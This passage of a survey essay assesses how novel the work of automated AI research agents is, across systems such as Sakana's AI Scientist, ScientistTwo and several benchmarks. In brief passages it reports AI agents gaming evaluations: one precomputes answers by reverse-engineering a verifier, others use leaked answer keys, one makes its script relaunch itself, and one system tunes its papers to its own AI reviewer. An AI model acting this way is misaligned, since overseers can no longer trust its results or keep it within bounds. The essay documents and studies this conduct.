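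ASI-ARCH, CFDN and the single-agent study do not report that any frontier model uses their designs. CFDN is only about two months old, and Meta could be using the AIRA designs without announcing it.

Companies take linear attention seriously. One of the human-designed models in Liu and colleagues' comparison uses Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot's Kimi team developed. A company would want evidence from much larger training runs before choosing an agent's design instead. ASI-ARCH and CFDN report results for models of up to 1.3 billion weights, while Kimi K2 has a trillion.

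## Automated scientists given whole research questions

An agent that designs an architecture is still trying to raise a score. Other systems start from a research topic or an open question, and have to choose a hypothesis, design experiments, interpret the results and write a paper. This gives them more freedom to produce a new concept, but it also makes their work harder to judge, because no program can check whether a paper has answered its question. Most of the evidence comes from human and AI reviewers, so its reliability depends largely on how well they recognize a new idea.

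### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI released the first version of its AI Scientist in August 2024. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes its four stages. A language model first proposes hypotheses from a problem description and some starting code. It then writes and runs experiments, revising them as results come in. Next it analyses the results and draws figures, and finally it writes a manuscript with references. People had to prepare the starting code for each topic, which limited what the system could study.

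*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that the system's papers cost $15 each, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the system wrote hundreds of them in a week. In one run, it added a command that made its experiment script relaunch itself repeatedly.

The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), works without human-written templates. Like AIDE, it explores experiments as a tree, and a separate agent manages the search. With the organizers' knowledge, the team submitted three manuscripts written entirely by the system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. None of the three met the main conference's standard, according to *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review*.

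Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* identifies the workshop as "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which specializes in negative results. The successful manuscript reported that an extra term in the training objective, meant to help networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, brought no clear benefit. Adding such a term is standard, so the idea would have been grade 3 at most even if it had worked.

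*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) is the peer-reviewed account of the whole project. Lu and colleagues found that the system's papers improve with more computing power, as judged by an automated reviewer they built.

### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana's next system, which came out in October 2026, is a pipeline with many more checks, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026). A project starts with a baseline program, a second program that scores changes to it, and rules about what may change. An ideation agent reads the history of earlier attempts but can't run anything. It has to commit to a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of criteria before an execution agent writes any code, which makes it harder to adjust the hypothesis to fit the result.

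Several such pairs work in parallel and share their conclusions. When the search ends, other agents run baselines and ablations on the best program, and each ablation may change only one thing. A writing agent drafts the paper and a map from its claims to the supporting data, and an auditing agent looks for overstated claims.

The ablations check whether the new part causes the gain, which is one of the four tests for a discovery. Another test, whether the idea is absent from prior work, gets much less attention. The pipeline has a literature search only at the writing stage, though the agents often look things up on the web earlier. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures captures novelty.

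Sakana submitted one paper made with a development version of the system, and ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted it as a talk. The reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The paper is about Error Diffusion, an old, biologically inspired way to train a neural network. Standard training passes errors backwards through the network to work out each weight's share of the error. Error Diffusion instead broadcasts one error signal to all neurons and changes each weight according to that signal and the activity of the two neurons it connects.

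One error signal is enough for a yes-or-no question. With ten possible answers there are ten errors, and each hidden neuron must be assigned one to learn from. The system's solution, "modulo error routing", assigns them in a regular pattern. With ten classes, modulo indexing would give neurons 3, 13 and 23 the error of the same class. The system also found several changes that stabilized training, and accuracy reached 96.7% on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained in the standard way do far better on CIFAR-10, so the result is of scientific rather than practical interest.

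Modulo error routing is a reasonable candidate for grade 4 because it is a new way of distributing errors within a known family of learning rules. It is a small step, since direct feedback alignment, an older method, already sends output errors straight to hidden neurons through fixed random connections.

People did a lot of the work around that idea. They chose the topic and the benchmarks, and wrote the first criteria, one of which prohibited hidden use of the standard training method. They moved the method to reinforcement-learning tasks and checked the code. They removed citations that didn't support the text and added the reference to the original work on Error Diffusion, which the system had left out. They also toned down claims, for example changing "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with" where the results were comparable. Before submission they inserted 664 words into a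 manuscript of about 3,800 and deleted 405, and they made larger changes after the reviews.

Lange and colleagues ran three further projects without human steering, and no outside reviewers have judged the resulting papers. One concerned Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a small set of extra weights so that a language model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Long documents are split into chunks, each with its own set of weights, and combining the sets mixes up the facts. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 first tried new architectures and training objectives, but scored no higher than 51.7% on a retrieval test. It then weighted each chunk by how well it matched the question, which raised the score to 90.8%, and two further changes raised it to 98.0%.

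The agent's diagnosis, that the problem lies in choosing the right chunk, is useful and goes beyond raising a score. But its solution recombines existing ideas, since search systems have always matched passages to questions. The solution also means the weights can't be final until someone has asked the question, which removes part of the original method's appeal.

The second project produced an optimizer that matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard method, on five of seven robot-control tasks that the search had not used. It keeps the basic CMA-ES updates and adds three tiny networks that scale them by a factor between one half and two. The optimizer is now part of evosax, a public software library, but this is weak evidence of adoption because Lange created evosax. In the third project, the system raised a small model's score on mathematics problems from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mainly by combining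 recently published reinforcement-learning techniques. Lange and colleagues say that these gains did not come from new mechanisms.

### ScientistTwo and its AI reviewers

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) make much bolder claims in *ScientistTwo*. The team, mostly at Google, gave its system 107 problems from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For each problem, the system lists the weaknesses of the human method and proposes fixes. Another agent scores these ideas for novelty. The system tries the highest-scoring ideas first, testing each on part of the benchmark before using all of it. After the system runs ablations and drafts a paper, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer rates the draft out of 10. If the rating is below 8, the system runs more experiments and revises the paper.

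ScientistTwo beat the human method on 86 of the 107 problems, at an average cost of $3,765. The average gain was 25.2% and the median 7.7%, so a few very large gains pulled up the average. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that people supplied the problems, datasets and metrics. Few open research questions come with a strong method to start from and a metric to improve.

DynaSpec-RAG, the example Nam and colleagues discuss at length, forecasts time series using similar stretches of past data. It shifts the retrieved curves so they start at the last observed value, splits them into slow and fast components, and learns how much weight to give each component at each time step. If retrieval doesn't help on validation data, the method turns it off. Compared with the best earlier method, it lowers mean squared error by 2.5% and mean absolute error by 0.2%. The work is careful,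 but it is grade 3 because every part is a familiar tool of signal processing or machine learning.

Nam and colleagues write that the system's papers get higher average ratings than human papers. The ratings come from two AI reviewers: ScholarPeer, whose score the system optimizes, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used to develop the system. The table shows average ratings out of 10 and the share of papers each reviewer would accept.

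| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Human, NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 (66%) | 5.5 (76%) |
| ScientistTwo, same problem set | 7.3 (88%) | 5.6 (76%) |
| Human, ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 (80%) | 6.1 (97%) |
| ScientistTwo, same problem set | 7.6 (94%) | 5.7 (69%) |

ScientistTwo has a large advantage over human papers only when the reviewer is ScholarPeer, which the system also uses to revise its papers. The Stanford reviewer's average works out at 5.8 for all 107 human papers, including five from ICLR, and 5.7 for ScientistTwo's 86. It would accept 88% of the human papers and 72% of ScientistTwo's, even though the 72% leaves out the 21 problems on which the system failed. On the ICML problems, a second round of revision raised the ScholarPeer rating from 6.9 to 7.6 but lowered the Stanford rating from 5.8 to 5.7, so by then the system was probably fitting its papers to ScholarPeer.

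Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of the papers with accepted human papers and rated the two groups equal overall, though the AI papers had better experiments and slightly weaker methods. This is the best evidence for ScientistTwo, and it suggests the papers are competent. It has little bearing on whether they contain new concepts, because the reviewers scored six aspects and novelty wasn't among them. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't consistently reach the level of papers with major conceptual breakthroughs, and they describe going beyond "local algorithmic refinements" as future work.

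### Peer review as a measure

Human peer review is a better test than an AI reviewer, but acceptance is still weak evidence of novelty. The conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second share is higher because only about a quarter of submissions are accepted. Many reviewers work outside their field, and NeurIPS doesn't ask them to verify every line.

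Papers are also cheap to generate. Suppose each of a system's papers has a 20% chance of acceptance. If its developers submit ten, the chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Research teams can report their successes and leave out their failures. Sakana did disclose its failures, but one acceptance out of three is a tiny sample, compatible at the 95% level with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* also reports failures. Its agents worked on four ideas, three of which failed before there was anything to publish. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a venue for research done by AI.

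Even perfectly consistent reviewing wouldn't separate new concepts from lesser kinds of novelty, because conferences rightly accept many papers that combine known techniques well. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. The paper presents a method for automating attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules, using a tree search over possible conversations. The result is useful, but tree search is one of the oldest methods in AI.

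AI reviewers don't solve the problem. In the ScientistTwo comparison, they gave two Zochi papers about 3 out of 10 and rejected both. If the ACL paper was one of the two, AI reviewers rejected a paper that human reviewers had accepted. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. Those scientists work in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, so the finding may not carry over fully to machine learning.

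### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test with better-informed graders. They call it a shadow evaluation because an agent follows the same question as a paper's authors without seeing what they found. The agent is given the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, so it can't have memorized the answer. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

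They used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first, "Personas", is about how the characters a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second, "TabPFN", is about models that make predictions from tables, and the task is to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data the model started from.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of language-model credit, separate GPU credit, and full web access. The six days include a 24-hour extension, which the team granted because the first drafts were weak even by the agents' own reviews. The team also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for more readable rewrites, but gave no advice about either research question.

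| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both overall scores are clearly in the rejection range. The Personas paper's highest score was for originality, and the graders saw new datasets and some new methods. They objected mainly to badly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the experiments.

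The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. One small finding from the Personas agent interested the graders. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

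The trouble began when the first ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes in the logs:

1. Poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated a failure there as final. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no usable signal exists, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

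2. Uncreative responses to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, and the agents' own reviewer never once recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

3. Failure to backtrack. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper about why they fail, and never started over.

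4. Poor awareness of resources. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.

5. Instruction drift. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cases of agents exploiting the evaluation, and the agents dropped attractive claims when their data didn't support them.

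The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a dataset in which the data had really shifted, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars going to writing the paper. It made no novel contribution either and showed most of the same failures.

The study is limited to two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed. Scaffold crashes also erased some of the agents' working memory, 14 times in one run and five in the other.

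Biased grading can't explain all the findings, because anyone can check the page count, the unspent budget and the artificial data. A more serious limitation is that newer models have since surpassed both of the models tested. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### A society of 936 agents

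Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published a far larger experiment in November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents were Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and wrote 936 studies. Most of the studies involved training or examining small open language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

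In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. The community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

One laboratory founded a journal, whose AI editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one, the verifier looked up the answer key. The editor's warning led another agent to check its own submission, and it found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

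These checks worked when agents looked at code. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. One editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion, a high rate for papers that already came with code and data.

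Agents also struggled to interpret results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect exists. Nguyen had objected to much the same inference in the TabPFN paper.

Ahmad and colleagues judged novelty in two ways. First, two Gemini models compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher on rigour and on how well their claims matched the evidence, but 0.39 points lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. The novelty gap is small and comes from models that read only the text, so it is weak evidence either way.

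The second comparison covers continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without erasing what it already knows. It compares 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from leading conferences.

| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| introduce a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| propose a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

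This gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is unfair to the agents. Unlike the agents' studies, the human papers had already passed a selection that favours new methods. The agents also got full credit for a negative result, so they had less reason to propose a fix. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

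Even so, 25 of the 125 studies (20%) introduced something. If one of these ideas had stood out to the other agents, they would probably have built on it, and their citations would form long chains. Maier reports that the chains were no deeper than random citation would produce. The citations therefore give no sign that any idea stood out to the other agents, although twelve weeks is a short time for an idea to spread.

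### Scaffold, budget and model

Defenders of automated scientists can reply, with some evidence, that all this depends on the scaffold, the budget and the model. ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and spent $3,765 per problem. The agents in the shadow evaluations used the same model and had $3,000, but the two systems' papers got very different grades. ScientistTwo's scaffold makes the model test several ideas, drop the bad ones, and change the method itself after a bad review, all of which the shadow agents neglected. In one project, on removing specific knowledge from a language model, such a revision raised the overall score from 0.897 to 0.916, compared with 0.705 for the human method.

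But ScientistTwo also had a metric and a published method to start from, and most of its graders were AIs, so its results can't be credited to the scaffold alone. Other evidence suggests scaffolds matter less than defenders hope. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs and asked it to repair the scaffold, but its changes didn't fix the main problems. Lange and colleagues ran the same models in different coding scaffolds within their pipeline, across 70 projects on five tasks. The choice of scaffold affected the ratings only slightly, and the choice of model affected them more.

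A larger budget seems unlikely to have helped the two Opus agents, which left more than half of their money unspent. It could have helped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, though it also needed to spend more carefully.

The argument from model generations is harder to answer. In the 70 projects, newer models tended to write papers with higher ratings. Kirgis and colleagues also found that Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers without its reasoning mode, so the quality of the model's thinking clearly matters. It is still unclear whether better models have better ideas. The ratings came from an AI reviewer and tended to rise with the score on the task (a correlation of 0.44), so they may mostly reflect better engineering.

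Jeff Clune, a co-author of the AI Scientist, expects more from communities of agents that build on their own discoveries. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune predicts "an open-ended process of endless scientific discovery". The 936 agents were an early test of such a community, and their shallow citation chains are evidence against his prediction so far.

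Defenders can also point to a small success of the first AI Scientist. *AI Finds A Way* reports that a human researcher independently pursued and published one of its more creative ideas. This shows that someone else thought the idea was worth the work, though not that anyone adopted it from the system. The idea came from a 2024 model, in a batch of hundreds of papers.

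## How often agents' solutions and ideas are new

One creative idea among hundreds of papers is weak evidence of what agents usually produce. Several studies have tried to measure how many solutions or proposals in a large set are new. Most find little novelty, but the results depend heavily on how each study measured novelty and what it compared the agents with.

### A count of 252 solutions

The most direct count comes from *Beyond Final Scores*, published in August 2026. The team gave seven models 36 tasks: 15 on speeding up software, ten puzzles, seven on developing AI models and four on CUDA kernels. Each task came with working but deliberately poor code, a time limit of two to 12 hours, and a verifier that scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting code and an expert's solution. Every model attempted every task three times, and the team kept the best of the three,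 which left 252 solutions.

Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the solutions into eight categories. For each one, it received the code changes, the agent's notes and a description of the task's standard technique, but not the expert's solution. It was told to label a solution "novel" only if a competent practitioner would not recognize its core idea as a known technique. A combination of twelve known optimizations did not qualify, however fast the result, and in doubtful cases the model had to choose a lesser category. People then reviewed every solution labelled novel.

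Of the 252 solutions, 111 (44%) combined several known techniques, which corresponds roughly to grade 3. Only three (1.2%) kept the label "novel" after human review. Another 122 fell into the five remaining categories, which include tuning constants, changing the training data and replacing a slow algorithm with a textbook one.

The other 16 (6.3%) were evaluation exploits, half of them by GPT-5.5. One task was to count the edits needed to turn one string into another, for a million pairs of strings. A Claude agent worked out how the verifier generated its random strings, computed all the answers during the warm-up, and looked them up once the timer had started. A measure of distance from known methods might rate this as highly original, but the judge's instructions exclude exploits from the novel category, no matter how clever they are.

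Three is probably an undercount by the study's own definition, because the reviewers could remove solutions from the novel category but didn't look for new ideas among those the judge had placed in other categories.

### The three novel solutions

GLM-5.2 designed a comparator, a logic circuit that determines which of two numbers is larger. Such circuits often need spare bits to hold intermediate results, but GLM-5.2's does not. It uses Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third bit is 1, to split values apart and then restore them. It combines these gates with algebraic normal form, a standard way of writing a logical function with only AND and exclusive-or.

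Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimates how the parts of the picture are moving, shifts the current frame accordingly, and corrects the remaining errors. Video compression has worked in much the same way for decades, so the idea is new only compared with the usual approach to this task.

LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its weights. The standard method uses gradients to rank the bits and then searches for a small set that does enough damage. LongCat found that it only needed to flip a few bits in the network's normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them.

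This last case also shows how instructions can steer a judge. The team left out any worked example of a novel solution because the judge might look for copies of it. But the instructions do give one illustration of novelty, turning a bit-flip attack into an analysis of which weight makes the network collapse, which is very close to what LongCat did.

The paper acknowledges that none of the three solutions contains a new technical primitive. The video and bit-flip solutions are each a 3 on the five-grade scale. The comparator is harder to place, but it also combines known parts, so quite possibly none of the three is conceptually new.

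None of the three novel solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models that scored highest when only the best attempts count. This is only weak evidence that stronger models are no more inventive. GLM-5.2 ranked second by average score. If novel solutions were spread over the seven models at random, the chance that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would have none is (5/7)³, or about 36%.

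### What to compare 1.2% with

A rate of 1.2% means little unless we know how often people find something new on the same tasks. The experts' 36 solutions could provide that comparison, but the study doesn't report how many were novel. The experts may have used only standard techniques. Even if none of their solutions were novel, a sample that small would be consistent with a true human rate of up to about 8%.

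The tasks also gave agents little reason to try anything new. One agent got the full score of 1.0 on an image-generation task by changing only constants, such as the learning rate and the image resolution. Another got full marks on a text-search task by using the kind of index that textbooks recommend. Choosing a standard technique is good judgment when it earns the maximum score. The team therefore limits its conclusion about novelty to optimization tasks and doesn't claim to know whether it extends to more open-ended research.

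For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that had received distinctions at leading conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring. An agent then has to come up with a method that beats the older ones, as the human researchers did, so its results can be compared with theirs.

An agent running on GPT-5 did this in one of 15 runs. Its method explains which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. The agent's method beat the withheld human method on only one of the task's two main measures, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the human method (0.602) and the best older method (0.573).

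The human success rate on these tasks is 100% only because the benchmark consists of problems that researchers solved. Nobody counted the researchers who tried the same problems and failed. The human papers in the 936-agent experiment had a similar advantage, so we cannot use either comparison to estimate how much less often agents have new ideas than a typical researcher does.

The agents' methods are more informative than how often they won. One task was continual learning, which the 936 agents had also studied. In more than 20 runs, the agents always combined low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights) with a penalty for changing whatever had mattered for earlier tasks. They called their methods SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA, but Garikaparthi and colleagues found that these were minor variations of one idea.

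The human method for this task also uses low-rank adapters, and its main idea is to separate the size of an update from its direction. It too is a modest variation within a known family of methods, yet its paper earned a talk at a top conference, so it would be unfair to demand more than that from agents. Still, the agents had 20 attempts and kept proposing the same variation.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave one agent a short description of the human idea. The agent implemented it faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the best older method. A low score on such a benchmark can therefore result from poor execution of a good idea.

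### InnoGym's two scores

InnoGym, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, gives a solution one score for how good it is and another for how different it is:

gain = the solution's performance − the best known performance
novelty = distance to the nearest known human solution

A positive gain means the agent beat the best human result. To find the distance between two solutions, the coding agent Codex first summarizes each in words and pseudocode. GPT-5 then rates how much they differ in six respects, from 0 (essentially the same) to 4 (a completely different paradigm). The distance is the average rating, rescaled to 0–100. A solution that differs from the closest human solution by two points in every respect has a novelty of 50. Only valid solutions receive a novelty score.

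Zhang and colleagues tested three scaffolds running on DeepSeek-V3.1 on ten of the benchmark's 18 tasks. None beat the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks none produced a valid submission.

The highest novelty score, 83, went to a solution that hardly worked. It scored 0.09 on a task of classifying images of cells, where entries on the human leaderboard ranged from 49.15 to 99.76. The agent that came closest to a human record was packing circles into a square. It fell 0.008 short of the record of 2.635, and its solution had a novelty score of 25.

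A solution can easily be novel if it doesn't have to work, so Zhang and colleagues classify solutions with high novelty and very poor performance as unsuccessful exploration. Novelty and performance were also in tension in ASI-ARCH, whose best designs had a smaller share of original components than its designs overall.

The three scaffolds' average novelty scores ranged from 47 to 57. For comparison, the average distance between two human solutions was about 65 on the eight tasks where at least one agent submitted something valid. This comparison is rough, because an agent's novelty score measures only the distance to the nearest human solution, which is naturally smaller than an average over all pairs. The agents' solutions may therefore have been about as far from human solutions as human solutions were from each other. Many of the agents' solutions performed badly, so some of that distance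 probably reflects mistakes.

The judge is another source of uncertainty, because Zhang and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones in only 11 cases. In the eight that involved short programs, the judge reliably ignored superficial changes such as renamed variables. In the other three, which used published methods, an expert rated how far a reference method was from a close relative and from a method with a qualitatively different approach. The judge ranked all three pairs correctly, but the average gap between its two ratings was 17 points, compared with 32 for the experts. For neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, it rated the two alternatives almost equally, at 50 and 54, while the expert gave them 42 and 67. If these few cases are typical, the judge can tell whether two methods differ but tends to understate the difference between a new part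 and a new approach, which matters most for conceptual novelty.

### Asking agents to be bolder

To test whether agents rarely produce new solutions because nobody asks them to, Zhang and colleagues told one of their agents, AIDE, to prioritize innovation on three tasks. Its novelty score rose on two of them, sharply on circle packing, but fell from 71 to 50 on the third. Its performance fell on all three.

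*Beyond Final Scores* took a less direct approach and had a model improve the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 studied how an agent running on LongCat-2.0 behaved on three software tasks, then revised the agent's standing instructions and automatic reminders over four rounds. The revised scaffold tells the agent to find out what the verifier rewards, protect its best verified version, and attempt one larger structural change when the score stops rising. After every five commits, a reminder prompts the agent to check whether progress has stalled.

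This reminder had a large effect on one task, which involved routing an agent's tool calls. The research agent had been refining a Python program. After the reminder, it switched to C, which usually runs much faster, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

Averaged over repeated attempts, the evolved scaffold raised scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on other software tasks. It also raised GPT-5.5's scores by 0.03, but showed no clear benefit on unrelated types of task.

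An agent can thus get stuck on small refinements even when it is capable of a larger change, and a simple reminder can be enough to get it to make one. But a larger change is not necessarily a newer one. The agent's best change was to rewrite slow Python in C, which programmers have long done, so it was grade 2. The count of three novel solutions comes from the original scaffold, and the evolved scaffold may or may not have produced more.

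### 37,802 ideas compared with human papers

If execution is the obstacle, agents might look more original when they only have to propose ideas. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this on a large scale in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They grouped papers from three leading machine-learning conferences into 19 research areas by shared references, then repeatedly gave a language model five related papers and asked it for a new research idea.

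The researchers combined six open models, with up to 35 billion weights, with four ways of generating ideas. One was a single prompt, and the other three came from existing research agents, including Sakana's AI Scientist. These three had the model criticize its own ideas, work in stages, or discuss the idea in different roles. The instructions for all four methods called for novelty, and one set called for an idea "unlike anything seen before". The combinations produced 37,802 usable ideas.

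To compare so many texts, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree, and it is 1 when they are identical. For example, the two-number lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
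|---|---|---|
| Similarity to others in the same research area | 0.82–0.84 | 0.77 |
| Similarity to the five starting papers | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average citations (for AI ideas, those of closely matching human papers) | 50.4 | 54.9 |

The AI ideas are more alike than human papers in the same area. Changing the model or the agent doesn't add much variety, because ideas from different models were almost as similar as ideas from the same model. Running many agents at once may therefore produce less variety than people hope.

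The ideas also stayed closer to the five papers they started from than human work did. The human work was a set of later papers that cite at least two of the same five, so both groups built on the same work. However, people read far more than five papers, which makes their work less close to any particular five. A larger version of the study, with 219,655 ideas from 12 scientific fields, partly supports this objection, because ideas from agents that could search the literature were farther from their starting papers than ideas from a single prompt, though still closer than human work.

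The citation result is the weakest of the three. The AI ideas were unpublished and had no citations, so Tang and Yang counted the citations of human papers with a similarity above 0.9 to an AI idea. These papers had 8% fewer citations than the average for their area and year. But there were only 2,359 matches, covering at most 6% of the ideas. The comparison leaves out the ideas most likely to be new, because an idea that resembles no existing paper can't have a match. Papers can also be cited often because their topic is popular, not just because they are original.

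The larger version estimates each idea's impact from the 20 human papers nearest to it. AI ideas again scored lower than later human work, by 21%. The method is crude, since a paper's neighbours only weakly predict its own citation count (a correlation of about 0.16).

That version also includes a small sample of ideas from GPT-5.4, which is much stronger than the open models. Its ideas scored about as well on estimated impact as later human papers, so the citation gap may be a weakness of small models. But GPT-5.4's ideas were the most tightly clustered of any model's, so using a stronger model seems to have made the ideas more promising without making them more varied.

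Tang and Yang also split each idea into a research question and a method. In the larger version, 90.4% of the ideas contained a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new question. The agents mostly kept the problem and changed how to solve it. Both figures are rough. A method or question counted as new if it was missing from those five papers, which is a very easy test for a method to pass. And when three language models checked the labels for research questions, they did not all agree on 26% of them, which is larger than the share of ideas with a new question.

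### What an embedding can miss

An embedding captures a text's topic better than it captures the one step that makes an idea work. The delta rule for linear attention differs from the simplest rule by a single correction term, which changes how the memory works. Summaries of the two rules would still share most of their vocabulary, so an embedding model would probably place them close together. A routine application of transformers to an unusual subject would be placed much farther from earlier papers, despite containing no new mechanism.

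Wording can also distort the comparison between people and machines, because language models have recognizable habits of phrasing that may make their ideas look more alike than they are. In the larger version of their study, Tang and Yang reduced this problem by having one model extract the questions and methods from both AI ideas and human papers in the same format. AI ideas were then on average 6% closer to the centre of their research area than human papers, compared with 25% in the version with 37,802 ideas. The two versions also cover different fields, so the change in format may not be the reason for the smaller gap, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

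The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The AI ideas were more concentrated in both versions, with every model and every type of agent. *ResearchGym* found the same thing by a different method, in which its researchers read what the agents had tried. But a narrow set of ideas can still include a new one, and average similarity can't rule out a few exceptional ideas among the 37,802.

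### Expert ratings before and after execution

Human experts can recognize a decisive step that an embedding misses. The best-known blind test with expert judges, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), initially favoured AI. In that study, 49 language-processing researchers wrote one idea each, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing who had written each one.

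On a ten-point scale, the experts rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Most of the human writers came up with their idea for the study, and on average they considered it about as good as their typical ideas rather than their best. The reviewers' agreement on which ideas belonged near the top or the bottom was only 56%, when guessing would give 50%. This makes any single rating unreliable, though an average over many ratings can still be informative.

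The same study found that when the agent generated 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct. This helps reconcile the experts' ratings with Tang and Yang's results, because a reviewer who sees one proposal can find it fresh without knowing that the agent has produced many near-copies of it.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed up with *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), in which 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. After execution, ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

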